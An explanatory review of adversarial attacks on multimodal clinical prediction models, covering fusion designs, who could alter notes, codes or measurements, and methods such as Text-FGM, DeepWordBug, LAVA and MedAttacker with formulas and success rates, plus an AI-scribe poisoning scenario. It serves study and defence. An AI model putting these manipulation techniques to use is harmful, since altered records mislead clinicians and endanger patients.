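# Adversarial attacks on multimodal clinical models and the consistency of altered records

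## What are multimodal clinical models, and who could alter part of a record?

A multimodal clinical model is a machine-learning system that predicts something about a patient from more than one kind of data, or modality. Hospitals collect several modalities for almost every patient, including notes from doctors and nurses, laboratory results, standard diagnosis codes assigned by coders, and images from scanners. A model may combine some of these to estimate the chance that a patient dies in intensive care, returns to hospital within thirty days, or has a particular disease.

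Anyone who can write to the record can in principle change what the model predicts. When the record contains several modalities, changing only one may make it inconsistent. For example, an edited note may no longer match the laboratory values. The unchanged values might keep the prediction correct, or the mismatch might reveal the edit, but it is also possible that neither happens.

### Notes, structured data and images

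Free text covers progress notes, discharge summaries and radiologists' written reports. It holds whatever has no field of its own on a form, such as the history and the clinician's reasoning and doubts. Wang, Park and colleagues (2020) point out in *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries* that genuine clinical notes contain so many misspellings and abbreviations that an odd word is weak evidence of tampering. Structured data is the coded and numerical part of the record: diagnosis codes, prescriptions, vital signs and laboratory values. Images include X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, which the model receives as grids of pixel values.

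People combine modalities because the information in them overlaps but isn't identical. *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning* (Huang, Pareek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chest X-ray that looks like pneumonia. If the patient has a fever and a raised white cell count, it probably is pneumonia, but if the patient has neither, a similar image may mean a collapsed area of lung, fluid, or cancer.

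Multimodal models in intensive care most often combine notes with structured data. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies, of which 46 used this pair and 16 paired structured data with images. The multimodal models improved modestly on the best single-modality model, with a relative gain of 4.4 per cent in the area under the curve, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk.

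The running example is an invented 67-year-old woman who takes lisinopril for blood pressure and ibuprofen for a bad knee. She comes into hospital after several days of vomiting. Her record has four parts.

| Part of the record | Modality | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | Free text | "Dehydration complicated by acute kidney injury. Ibuprofen and lisinopril stopped on day 3. Repeat kidney function within a week." |
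| Creatinine, days 1 to 4 | Structured data | 0.9, 1.4, 2.1, 2.6 mg/dL |
| Diagnosis codes | Structured data | N17.9 (acute kidney failure, unspecified), E86.0 (dehydration), I10 (high blood pressure) |
| Medication list | Structured data | Lisinopril and ibuprofen, both with a stop date of day 3; intravenous fluids |

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a rising value means the kidneys are failing. Clinicians usually diagnose acute kidney injury when creatinine reaches one and a half times its baseline within a week, and hers nearly tripled. Both of her regular drugs can harm kidneys that are already short of fluid, which explains the stop dates. All four parts of the record are consistent with each other. Suppose the hospital uses a model to predict from this record whether she will return within thirty days.

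### How a model encodes and fuses them

Before a multimodal model can combine text with blood test results, an encoder converts each modality into a list of numbers called features. In the intensive-care studies, the text encoder was usually a model related to BERT, a language model that developers train on large amounts of text and then adapt. The encoder for structured data was usually a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in the order they were taken. For images, it was usually a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network.

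Fusion is the step at which the model combines the modalities. In early fusion, the model joins the lists of features end to end and computes one prediction from the combined list. Many reviewers use that name only for designs in which the encoders stay fixed, and use "intermediate" or "joint" fusion when training adjusts the encoders and the final layers together. Early fusion in the broad sense covers both, since both combine features before making any prediction. This is the dominant design: of the 86 intensive-care studies, 54 used intermediate fusion and 14 used early fusion in the narrow sense. *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning and Machine Learning Applications* likewise found that most models of patients' data over time concatenate the features of each modality. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) criticises concatenating or averaging features without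 weighting them, because this ignores what each modality is good for.

Late fusion joins predictions. Each modality gets its own complete model, and a simple rule merges the outputs. Huang and colleagues list averaging, majority voting, weighted voting, and a further small classifier that takes the separate predictions as its input. The plainest rule is a sum:

*prediction = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ*

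where *pᵢ* is the probability from modality *i* and the weights *wᵢ* add up to one. Say the note model gives the invented patient a readmission risk of 0.80 and the structured-data model gives 0.60. With equal weights the result is 0.70. If someone rewrites the note so that its model outputs 0.10, the result falls to 0.35, and a hospital that acts on anything above 0.5 no longer acts. There is a limit to this, though. With a weight of one half, no edit to the note can lower the sum by more than 0.40. The limit disappears if the model adds raw scores that have no upper or lower bound, because one extreme score can then outweigh everything else.

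*Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026) used both early and late fusion on the same Swedish cancer patients. The early-fusion model used a single table containing each patient's fixed characteristics and laboratory values averaged over time. It excluded text, which would not fit in the table. The late-fusion model included text and weighted each modality by how well its own model had performed in validation. These choices affect what information an attacker can manipulate. For example, averaging would reduce the invented patient's creatinine series to a single number, 1.75, removing its most informative feature, the steep rise, before any attack.

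### The formal definition of a single-modality attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong, usually with a change small enough to escape notice. The change is called the perturbation, and the limit on its size is the perturbation budget. The correct answer stays the same because the patient has not changed.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, wrote down the version for one modality. They worked outside medicine, on kitchen videos, road scenes and clips of people giving opinions, but the definition carries over directly. Let *f* be a model with *k* modalities, *xᵢ* the modality under attack, *x₋ᵢ* all the others, and *y* the correct answer. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker looks for the change *d* that solves

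*maximise L(f(xᵢ + d, x₋ᵢ), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε*

Here ‖*d*‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. The formula includes the other modalities *x₋ᵢ* because the model still uses them, but the attacker cannot change them. Averaging this worst-case loss over many inputs and comparing it with the ordinary loss shows how much the model depends on modality *i* being unaltered.

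The formula needs two changes for hospital records. Maximising the loss produces any wrong answer, but an attacker with a motive generally wants a particular one, such as a higher risk score. That attacker instead minimises the loss for the chosen output, and the rest of the definition stays the same. The budget also needs a different measure for text and codes, because a small *d* can be added to pixels and laboratory values but not to words or codes. For text, researchers count changes. Yang and Lin's team allowed one replaced word per sentence, and Wang and colleagues capped the changes to discharge summaries at 4, 8 or 16 per cent of the words. For codes, the natural measure is how many an attacker adds, deletes or swaps.

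None of these counts measures clinical meaning. Adding "no" before "acute kidney injury" in the invented summary is a one-word edit, about the smallest possible, but it reverses the diagnosis. Changing every creatinine value by 0.1 alters more items but would mean nothing to a doctor.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters to calculate which change to the input raises the loss fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and typically submits altered inputs and observes the output, which may be a full probability or only a yes or no. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) expect hospital staff to have black-box access, since they use the model every day but cannot see its parameters (*SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI). The company that hosts the model has white-box access. White-box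 results are useful to people outside that company mainly as an estimate of the worst case.

The attacks described so far change the input of a finished model. An attacker can also corrupt the model's training data, which security researchers call poisoning. Poisoning requires earlier and usually longer access, but people who can alter a model's input often have that access too, because developers later use patient records to train models.

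### Who can write to which part, and why

Courts and companies have documented cases of people falsifying medical records, and these cases provide evidence about access and motive. The evidence on attacks that alter one modality to mislead a multimodal clinical model comes instead from experiments, which show how models respond. The experiments lean heavily towards images. In the research that Chang and Liu's team surveyed, 41.1 per cent of the work dealt with image diagnosis and 2 per cent with predicting the risk of disease.

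*Dictation and transcription.* A clinician's dictated discharge summary often passes through a third party's system before it enters the record. Wang and colleagues targeted the summary for this reason. Their experiment used real intensive-care records and is among the few that pair notes with tables. A compromised dictation service could change the invented patient's summary but not her creatinine values. This case fits the formal definition best, but it is hypothetical, since Wang and colleagues present it as a point of exposure and cite no incident.

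AI scribes, which draft the note from a recording of the consultation, open a similar route. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi (2026) describes a scenario in which a group of people book real appointments and recite scripted histories. The scribe turns these into notes, which enter the record, and models later trained on the record learn the false pattern. Abtahi estimates the cost at 50,000 to 200,000 dollars, rates confidence in the scenario as low, and notes that it has no precedent. The paper presents all eight of its scenarios as projections.

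Patients seldom have access to a hospital's systems, but they supply some of the data, and telemedicine has increased their share. Chang and colleagues suggest that a patient might hide a stigmatized condition, or exaggerate a condition to move up a surgical waiting list. The invented patient could deny taking ibuprofen, but she could do little to change her creatinine level.

*Coders and the organisations that bill* have a financial motive, and the evidence here is much firmer. In Medicare Advantage, the part of the US programme for older people that private insurers run, the government pays more for patients whose diagnosis codes predict higher costs. In January 2026 affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian insurer and hospital group, agreed to pay 556 million dollars to settle claims about such codes. According to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay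 $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the company searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then pressed doctors to add them to the notes of past visits, often months and sometimes more than a year later. Becker's ASC's *Kaiser’s $556M Medicare Advantage whistleblower lawsuit* reports that the government put the total at roughly 500,000 added diagnoses and about a billion dollars in improper payments. These remain allegations, and the settlement included no finding of liability.

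Of the recorded cases, the Kaiser case comes closest to an adversarial attack on a model. The payment rule is a formula that turns codes into an expected cost, so the alleged conduct amounts to changing a formula's inputs to obtain a chosen output. The alleged additions went into the notes as well as the codes, because Medicare requires the record of a face-to-face visit to support each diagnosis. An auditor who compared the notes with the codes would have found that they agreed.

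*Clinicians and other insiders.* A treating doctor writes the note, chooses the diagnoses and prescribes the drugs. In January 2026 a grand jury in Texas indicted a transplant surgeon who, prosecutors allege, entered false statements in the records of people waiting for a liver. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, in *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients’ medical records*, the patients stayed on the waiting list but could not receive organ offers, some of them for months, and neither they nor the rest of their care team knew. The surgeon pleaded not guilty (KPRC, *Memorial Hermann physician accused of falsifying records to deny patients life-saving care*, 2026), and the case was still before the court in August (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records*,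 2026). If the allegations are true, a few false entries by an authorised user were enough to change what later happened to patients, without any technical skill.

There have also been convictions, though for somewhat different conduct. Weaver (2026), in *Florida doctor, staff members convicted of falsifying clinical trials*, reports that a doctor and several research-centre employees were convicted of falsifying data in trials of new drugs, which are research data and not care records. In *Texas Man Sentenced to 27 Months in Prison*, the Department of Justice describes a former systems administrator who used passwords from an old job to delete a clinic's patient records. The clinic stopped treating patients until it had restored its system. Deletion on that scale is obvious, but a subtle edit by the same person might have gone unnoticed.

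Abtahi lists more insiders, in more ordinary roles: radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation staff, data analysts, and research coordinators. All of them add to the record as part of their jobs.

Chang and colleagues think insurers and other outside organisations may have the strongest financial motive to alter a record, since their profits can depend directly on what a model predicts. These organisations have little access of their own and would probably need an insider's help.

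*Intruders.* On 22 February 2026 someone altered records in MediMap, a private platform that New Zealand care homes, hospices and community health services use to manage prescriptions. RNZ (2026) reported that staff logged in to find living residents marked as dead. The company confirmed changes to names, dates of birth, care locations, assigned prescribers and resident status, according to Insurance Business' *MediMap seeks urgent court orders after cyber patient data incident*, and some residents had been renamed Charlie Kirk, after the American activist shot dead the year before. A person who claimed responsibility denied any political or financial motive and gave no other, according to Insurance Business' *Self-described MediMap hacker reports erasing seized health data*.

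In the MediMap incident, an outsider altered live patient records, whereas most reported intrusions involve copying data. For example, *Electronic health record company says customer data stolen in breach* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers with a vendor's credentials reached the records company Veradigm in 2026 and downloaded personal data but, by the company's account, touched no clinical data. The MediMap changes were crude, and staff spotted them quickly. They are evidence that outsiders can get write access, but not much evidence about whether anyone with that access would make the small, careful changes that researchers study.

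### Distortions in coded data as points of attack

Coded data departs from the patient's real condition even when nobody is attacking it. Stummer (2026) catalogues these distortions and attributes them to documentation workflows, billing incentives and terminology that differs between systems. *The Ontological Attack Surface*, a July 2026 preprint, treats each known distortion as something an attacker could exploit. "Ontological" here refers to the classification systems that turn a consultation into codes. In the preprint's view, security researchers have concentrated too much on small perturbations of a model's input, when the easier target in administrative systems is a channel that already distorts the data.

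*The Ontological Attack Surface* (2026) supports this with three sets of data. In 275 real hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public research database, 31.2 per cent of the code assignments were "unspecified", and a false-positive rate of 25.8 per cent remained under every scoring method. In aggregate data from 23 primary-care practices, the code for COVID-19 carried so much information that it could overshadow others. The third set comes from a simulation with 1,000 synthetic patients, described more fully in *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop*. Ordinary accidental drift produced a total error of 0.31 on the simulation's own scale. A single large injection of false data raised that only to 0.39, while small, persistent distortions that the system fed back into itself raised it to 2.94.

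The real-world measurements are of distortion that occurred without an attacker. The attack exists only in the simulation, where the result depends on how strongly the designers let errors feed back. An earlier paper in the same line, *Adversarial Ontology* (2026), calls its own list of threats anticipatory, but it cites evidence that AI coding assistants already push the billing level of consultations up by 8 to 13 percentage points, so the codes are under pressure whether or not anyone intends it. The preprint is best read as an argument, accompanied by measurements, that an attacker who nudges codes in the direction they already lean will be hard to distinguish from ordinary error. That argument seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that such an attacker exists, or that a model which also uses notes and laboratory values would be misled.

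### The assumption that an attacker cannot change everything

Much of the work on defending multimodal models assumes that some part of the input remains uncorrupted. Wang and colleagues write that "it is not realistic for an adversary to attack all modalities". They reason that some data are harder to manipulate than others, and that a coordinated edit is difficult to compute because the change that misleads a text model is unrelated to the change that misleads a model of laboratory values. Yang and Lin's team argue that several sensors seldom fail together, particularly when they are physically separate.

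The hardware argument doesn't apply well to hospitals. A camera and a laser scanner on a car are independent devices, but one doctor may write the note, pick the diagnosis and order the drug within five minutes. That doctor can make all three agree using medical knowledge, without computing anything.

The assumption is therefore more plausible for some actors than for others. It holds well for a compromised dictation service and for a patient who gives a false history. It probably holds for an intruder confined to one platform, as the MediMap intruder seems to have been. It fails for a billing organisation that can have both notes and codes amended, and for an administrator whose passwords give access to the whole network. For an AI scribe, it depends on the set-up, because software that both drafts the note and suggests the codes will carry a false statement into both.

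Clinicians fall outside the formal definition because they can change more than one modality, but they generally cannot change all the data. The invented patient's doctor could remove the kidney injury from the summary, delete N17.9 and erase the reason for stopping ibuprofen. Her creatinine values would still come from the laboratory's analyser, through a system the doctor can read but normally cannot edit. The codes and the creatinine series both count as structured data, so the boundaries between modalities do not match the limits of one person's access. For most insiders, a weaker assumption is more plausible, namely that the record contains at least one measurement they did not write. A defence that relies on this assumption needs a way to identify that measurement.

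## How are notes, codes and measurements altered to change a prediction?

Most attacks on clinical records work in two steps. The attacker first finds out which parts of the input the prediction depends on most, then looks for replacements that move the prediction toward a wrong result. The first step is much the same for a discharge summary, a list of diagnosis codes and a series of blood tests. The second differs a lot, because an attacker can change a creatinine value by a tenth but has to replace a diagnosis code with a different one.

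Nearly all the published experiments attack a model that reads only one modality, either notes or tables. Their success rates may not apply to a fused model, which could be more or less vulnerable.

### Two attacks on discharge summaries

Wang and colleagues attacked ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT adapted to clinical notes, which predicted from the discharge summary whether a patient would return to hospital within thirty days. The summaries came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays, and covered 34,560 patients, with 2,963 positive labels for readmission and 48,150 negative ones. The model had an area under the curve of 0.768, which means it ranked a patient who returned above one who did not about 77 per cent of the time. The study used laboratory values and vital signs only to detect the attacks, not as inputs to ClinicalBERT.

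The first attack, Text-FGM, applies the fast gradient method to text. A language model can't calculate with words, so its first layer turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. Text-FGM is a white-box attack. It computes the gradient of the loss, written ∇*L*, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the embedding that way:

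*emb(x)′ = emb(x) + ε · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂*

Dividing the gradient by its own length ‖∇*L*‖₂ leaves only a direction, and ε sets how far to go. The new point usually lies between words, so the attack looks for the real word whose embedding is closest:

*x_adv = NNS(emb(x)′)*

where NNS stands for nearest-neighbour search.

The invented patient's summary contains the sentence "Ibuprofen and lisinopril stopped on day 3". In a simplified example where embeddings have two numbers instead of hundreds, "stopped" is at (0.2, 0.5) and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. With ε = 0.5, the step is (0.3, 0.4) and the new point is (0.5, 0.9). If "held" is at (0.1, 0.6) and "resumed" is at (0.6, 0.8), "resumed" is much closer to the new point, so the attack changes the sentence to "Ibuprofen and lisinopril resumed on day 3".

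The example is invented. Wang and colleagues class Text-FGM with the attacks that substitute synonyms, but its formula doesn't require a synonym. Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, so their embeddings can be close, and the attack could replace a word with its opposite.

The original Text-FGM perturbs a whole text at once. Wang and colleagues instead changed one word at a time, starting with the most important, to limit the number of changes.

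DeepWordBug, the second attack, needs no gradient. It scores each word by how much the model's output depends on it, then swaps, substitutes or deletes a character in the highest-scoring word. It repeats this until the prediction flips or the number of changed words reaches the limit. A human reader easily reads "kindey" as "kidney", but ClinicalBERT has no vocabulary entry for it and splits it into unfamiliar fragments, so the model loses much of the information the word provided.

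Both attacks succeeded often, and more often as the limit on changed words rose from 4 to 8 to 16 per cent. At 8 per cent, Text-FGM changed the prediction in almost 80 per cent of cases. That limit allows up to 80 changed words in a 1,000-word summary, which is a lot for an attack meant to go unnoticed.

The same study gives accuracy figures that are hard to reconcile with the 80 per cent. ClinicalBERT's accuracy was 0.672 on unaltered summaries. Under Text-FGM, without any defence, it fell to 0.483, 0.450 and 0.407 at the three limits, so the model was wrong more often than right at each. If the attack had flipped 80 per cent of the correct predictions, accuracy at the 8 per cent limit would have fallen to about 0.13. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the accuracy figures may pool altered and unaltered summaries.

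It is unclear how much of this is due to the strength of the attacks and how much to the weakness of the target model. A model with an area under the curve of 0.768 probably scores many patients close to its decision threshold, where a small change to the input is enough to change the prediction.

### Misspellings and changed meanings

A spelling checker separates Text-FGM from DeepWordBug quite well. Text-FGM inserts only real words, so an altered summary contains about as many misspellings as an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues plotted the distributions of misspellings in altered and ordinary summaries and found them difficult to tell apart. DeepWordBug creates strings that aren't words, and more of them as the limit rises, so its distribution moves visibly away from that of clean notes. The ordinary typing errors in clinical notes still make DeepWordBug somewhat harder to detect when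 it makes only a few changes.

Wang and colleagues describe texts altered by Text-FGM as indistinguishable to a human, but they support this with a few printed examples and report no test with readers. A study outside medicine gives good reason to doubt the claim. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examines four word-substitution attacks on BERT. The researchers asked people to judge individual substitutions and combined the answers with a probabilistic analysis. They found that between 96 and 99 per cent of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning of the text. An extra processing step after training brought the success rates of the best attacks below 5 per cent. They conclude that these attacks succeed mainly by feeding the model poor data.

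This matters more in medicine than in the ordinary text classification that they studied. If a substitution turns "stopped" into "resumed", a model that changes its readmission estimate has responded to a false statement, much as a doctor who trusted the summary would, and has not obviously malfunctioned. A reported success rate can therefore mix cases in which an irrelevant word changed the prediction with cases in which a false statement about the patient did. A better language model would fix the first kind, but fixing the second requires another source of information about the patient, such as the medication list with its stop dates.

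Attacks can preserve a text's meaning by taking replacement words from medical vocabulary. *BBAEG* (2021), an attack on classifiers of biomedical text, matches the names of diseases and drugs to entries in a knowledge base and replaces them with listed synonyms, which may be several words long. It also alters characters. Synonym replacement lowered accuracy by 35 per cent on average, nearly as much as misspelling words by rotating their characters, which lowered it by 38 per cent. The drop varied more between classifiers than between these two methods. Classifiers built on SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, lost 40 to 50 per cent, while RoBERTa, a more heavily trained variant of BERT, lost only 10 to 20 per cent even with 20 to 25 per cent of the words changed.

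Newer work often uses a language model to write the altered text instead of searching word by word. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test of medical language models, uses a prompt that lists the permitted changes, which include swapping one medical entity for another, inserting a negation, using a confusing abbreviation, and misspelling a medical term. This method can produce fluent text, which nearest-neighbour substitution seldom does.

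Larger models have not eliminated the problem. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) still describes language models as sensitive to minor wording changes. It cites an earlier experiment in which added distractor sentences lowered performance by 20 per cent for a small LLaMA 2 model and by 38 per cent for Mistral. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. All four models are now old, so these figures are of limited use.

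### Laboratory values and vital signs

Measurements are mathematically easier to attack than notes because they are numbers. The attacker can change them by following the gradient, without then having to convert the result into a real word.

The early reference point is Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*. They took 37,559 patient series from MIMIC-III, each with six vital signs and thirteen laboratory values over 48 hours. Their target was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a form of memory, which predicted death in hospital with an area under the curve of 0.9094. The attack searches for an altered record *X̃* that solves

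*minimise max{Z_y(X̃) − Z_t(X̃), −κ} + λ‖X̃ − X‖₁*

Here *Z_y* is the model's raw score for its present answer and *Z_t* is its score for the answer the attacker wants. The first term shrinks as *Z_t* rises relative to *Z_y*, and stops shrinking once *Z_t* exceeds *Z_y* by κ, which is usually zero. The second term is λ times the sum of the absolute sizes of all the changes, a penalty that tends to leave most values unchanged. The algorithm takes a step along the gradient, resets any change smaller than λ to zero, and repeats until the prediction changes.

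Attackers usually alter images by making tiny changes everywhere. Sun and colleagues argue that this approach is poorly suited to medical records, because many simultaneous changes can together indicate a disease the patient never had. Their example is an attack that adds both high blood pressure and heart failure to the record of someone with neither. A few larger changes are less likely to suggest a new illness, though each is easier to see.

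The attack turned predicted survival into predicted death for more than half of the patients by changing 3 per cent of the values, or about 27 of 912 (19 variables over 48 hours). No change exceeded 0.15 of the variable's range, and the average change was under 0.02. Turning predicted death into predicted survival was harder. Changes clustered in the most recent hours, which influence an LSTM most.

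If creatinine ran from 0 to 4 mg/dL in the cleaned data, a limit of 0.15 of the range would allow changes of up to 0.6 mg/dL. That is enough to lower the invented patient's second value from 1.4 to 0.8 and remove the first sign of kidney injury. A doctor who read 0.9, 0.8, 2.1, 2.6 might suspect a laboratory error, but probably nothing more.

The direction of the changes can also look strange to a clinician. In one patient whom the model expected to live, the attack changed the prediction to death by raising carbon dioxide in the blood and lowering sodium and creatinine, although lower creatinine would seem to make death less likely. A falsely high sodium value about eight hours before the prediction pushed the model towards survival, while one at the last hour pushed it towards death. The attack exploits the associations the model has learned, some of which have no medical basis.

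Hospitals don't run most blood tests every hour, so many of the 912 values in this experiment were never measured. Sun and colleagues filled the gaps with the patient's own average. An algorithm can alter a filled-in value, but a person with access to the real record can't, because the record has no entry there. The 3 per cent figure may therefore be optimistic for an attacker. Sun and colleagues, though, wanted to show clinicians which measurements deserve extra care, and they deliberately left the attack without strict constraints. *Susceptible temporal patterns discovery* continued in the same direction in 2021 with TSAttack, which uses the time structure of MIMIC-III records to make the search more efficient.

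More recent experiments restrict the attacker to more realistic access. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, studied a system that predicts blood glucose for people with type 1 diabetes and recommends an insulin dose. Their attacker can alter only the glucose sensor readings, but can read insulin doses, carbohydrate intake and heart rate and use them to keep the false readings plausible. The attacker aims to make the system predict high glucose when the patient's glucose is normal or low, which could lead to a dangerous insulin overdose.

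The target was again an LSTM, and the data came from twelve patients over eight weeks. In an earlier study by the same group, which covered six of the twelve, the attack's success rate varied widely between patients, from 67.4 to 100 per cent for fasting readings and from 44.2 to 97.9 per cent for readings after meals. The patients on whom the attack succeeded least often tended to have a larger share of normal readings in their history, though with so few patients this is only weak evidence of a pattern.

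Elnawawy and colleagues allowed large changes. A false fasting reading could lie anywhere from 125 to 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the dataset, so a true reading of 90 could become 300 and still count as physiologically possible. The rest of the data might reveal the change, for instance if the patient had eaten nothing and taken the usual insulin.

Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, took a different kind of table, the answers to a national health survey in the United States. The dataset has 182,630 records, and the target is a model that chooses which question to ask next and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. Liu ran six white-box attacks. The simplest takes a single step,

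*x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J)*

where *J* is the loss. Using only the sign of the gradient moves every answer by the same amount, up or down. A repair step then adjusts the altered answers until they satisfy a set of medical rules. This attack succeeded in 33.08 per cent of cases, and AutoAttack, which combines four methods, in 64.70 per cent. People answer surveys themselves, so an attack on these data is closer to a patient who gives false answers than to tampering with a laboratory system. Few patients could calculate the gradient, however, and the results are best taken as a worst case.

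General-purpose forecasting models, trained on many kinds of time series, share this weakness. Outside medicine, *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) found that small, deliberately chosen changes to the input could severely degrade these models' forecasts or steer them to an output the attacker chose.

### Diagnosis codes across visits

A patient's coded history is a sequence of visits, each with an unordered set of codes. The smallest possible change is to remove, replace or add one code. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) uses all three kinds of change to attack models that rank patients by urgency. A gradient can help the attacker estimate which codes influence the prediction most, but the attacker can't follow it in small steps.

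An, Xiao and colleagues (2019) present an attack called LAVA in *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*. LAVA selects which features to change using a saliency map, which scores how strongly each feature affects the model's output, and the model's attention, the weights that some networks assign to different parts of the input. It aims to make few changes and to avoid those that a reviewer would most easily detect. Against models with attention, it lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08. This measure is high when a model finds the true cases without raising many false alarms, so at 0.08 the model was close to useless for most purposes.

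An independent rerun confirms that the attack is strong, though it used a different measure. Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, applied LAVA to RETAIN, a recurrent model whose attention weights show which visits and entries drove a prediction. RETAIN's accuracy at predicting death on MIMIC-III fell from 81 to 43 per cent. Its accuracy at predicting high blood pressure on Henan-Renmin, a dataset of 110,300 patients with 62 features from basic examinations and tests, fell from 73 to 44 per cent. The classes in the second dataset were mostly balanced, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The attack must have been reversing predictions, since random damage would not take accuracy below chance.

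LAVA is a white-box attack. In *MedAttacker*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) built a black-box attack, which they consider more realistic. They used insurance claims from three datasets, for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. Patients averaged about 40 visits, with four or five codes per visit.

MedAttacker first measures how much the model's score changes when it adds each visit to the history. Within a visit, it measures the importance of a code *c* as

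*F(V) − F(V − c)*

where *F(V)* is the score for the full history and *F(V − c)* the score without that code. These numbers become starting probabilities for choosing where to attack. The algorithm then tries different positions and learns from the results which ones pay off, a form of reinforcement learning. At each chosen position it tests up to ten codes from the same clinical category and keeps the one that moves the score most.

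In one example, a model called HiTANet gave a patient a heart failure score of 0.70. MedAttacker replaced three codes:

- alcohol abuse (305.00) with alcohol dependence in remission (303.93)
- low back pain (724.2) with a neck disorder (723.8)
- chronic airway obstruction (496) with another form of chronic bronchitis (491.8)

The score fell to 0.33 and the prediction changed. Ye and colleagues consider the altered record reasonable to a human because each replacement comes from the same category. Each replacement does seem reasonable on its own, but the alcohol code changed only at the second visit, and the next two visits still record alcohol abuse. Someone reading the visits in order would see remission and then an apparent relapse, which is possible in a real patient but is a different clinical history. It is also odd that a code for back pain helps decide a prediction of heart failure.

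With at most five replacements among 20 accessible visits, the average attack success rate across three target models was 11.83 per cent for heart failure, 14.55 per cent for kidney disease and 15.30 per cent for dementia. Random replacement succeeded about 1 per cent of the time. Against HiTANet on heart failure, the success rate was 23.05 per cent. Tripling the limit to fifteen replacements raised it to 30.52 per cent, while keeping the limit at five and doubling the accessible visits to 40 raised it to 31.33 per cent.

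Lack of access to the model's internals reduced the attacker's success surprisingly little. Against RETAIN, the white-box attack LAVA succeeded in 12.34, 10.85 and 11.39 per cent of cases on the three datasets, and the black-box attack MedAttacker in 8.98, 8.84 and 14.68 per cent. MedAttacker succeeded more often on the small dementia dataset, and Ye and colleagues suggest that the gradients may have been inaccurate there.

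They also recommend building models on the Transformer, the architecture behind BERT, because SAnD, the only Transformer they tested, resisted attacks best. Their results only partly support this. Attacks changed SAnD's prediction in 3.46 per cent of heart failure cases and 4.40 per cent of dementia cases, but in 12.93 per cent of kidney disease cases, where RETAIN was more resistant.

MedAttacker's rate of 12 to 15 per cent is not directly comparable with the almost 80 per cent for discharge summaries, so the difference does not show that codes are safer. Ye and colleagues divided the number of flipped predictions by the whole test set, including patients the model had already misclassified. They also allowed five changes in a history of well over a hundred codes, while Text-FGM could change one word in twelve.

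Attacks can also target RETAIN's attention weights themselves. In *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*, Razmi, Lou and colleagues (2023) altered vital signs and laboratory values to change the explanation without changing the prediction. Their attack minimises the distance to a false explanation, such as another patient's, while penalising large edits and any change in the predicted class. A hospital that monitored only the predictions would not notice the attack, but a clinician who used the explanation to decide what to treat could be misled.

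### Differences between the modalities

| | Free text | Diagnosis codes | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual meaning of "small" | Few words changed | Few codes removed, replaced or added | Few values changed, each by little |
| Use of a gradient | On embeddings, followed by a search for a real word | To rank codes by influence | Directly on the values |
| What a reader might notice | Misspellings, or a word that doesn't fit the sentence | A history that makes little sense from visit to visit | A jump that breaks the trend |

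An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, whereas comparable attacks on text visibly change the page. Watson and Al Moubayed attacked a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and reduced its accuracy from 82 per cent to zero. Their algorithm kept altering each image until the model misclassified it, so the fall to zero is less impressive than it looks.

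Changing a few codes, like changing a few words, can greatly alter a record's meaning. Replacing the invented patient's N17.9 with N17.0 changes only one code, within the same category, but it adds a claim that her kidney tubules are damaged. Razmi and colleagues similarly object to limits borrowed from images, arguing that a cap on the largest single change fails to capture trends over time.

People probably read codes less closely than notes or measurements. The next doctor may read a discharge summary in full, and a ward team follows a creatinine series closely while the patient is ill. Lists of codes often go mainly to billing software, and every replacement that MedAttacker makes is a valid code. The experiments with codes, like those with notes, rely on the researchers' judgement of what looks reasonable.

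Attackers depend less on gradients than they once did. Attacks on general tables now often combine methods. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), a study outside medicine, uses one attack that pairs gradient steps with an evolutionary-style search that needs only the model's output. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) tested black-box attacks with and without rules that keep the table valid, and found that the rules added little computing time. Many older attacks lack such rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tables and counted 13 that respected fixed fields, valid formats and relations between fields together.

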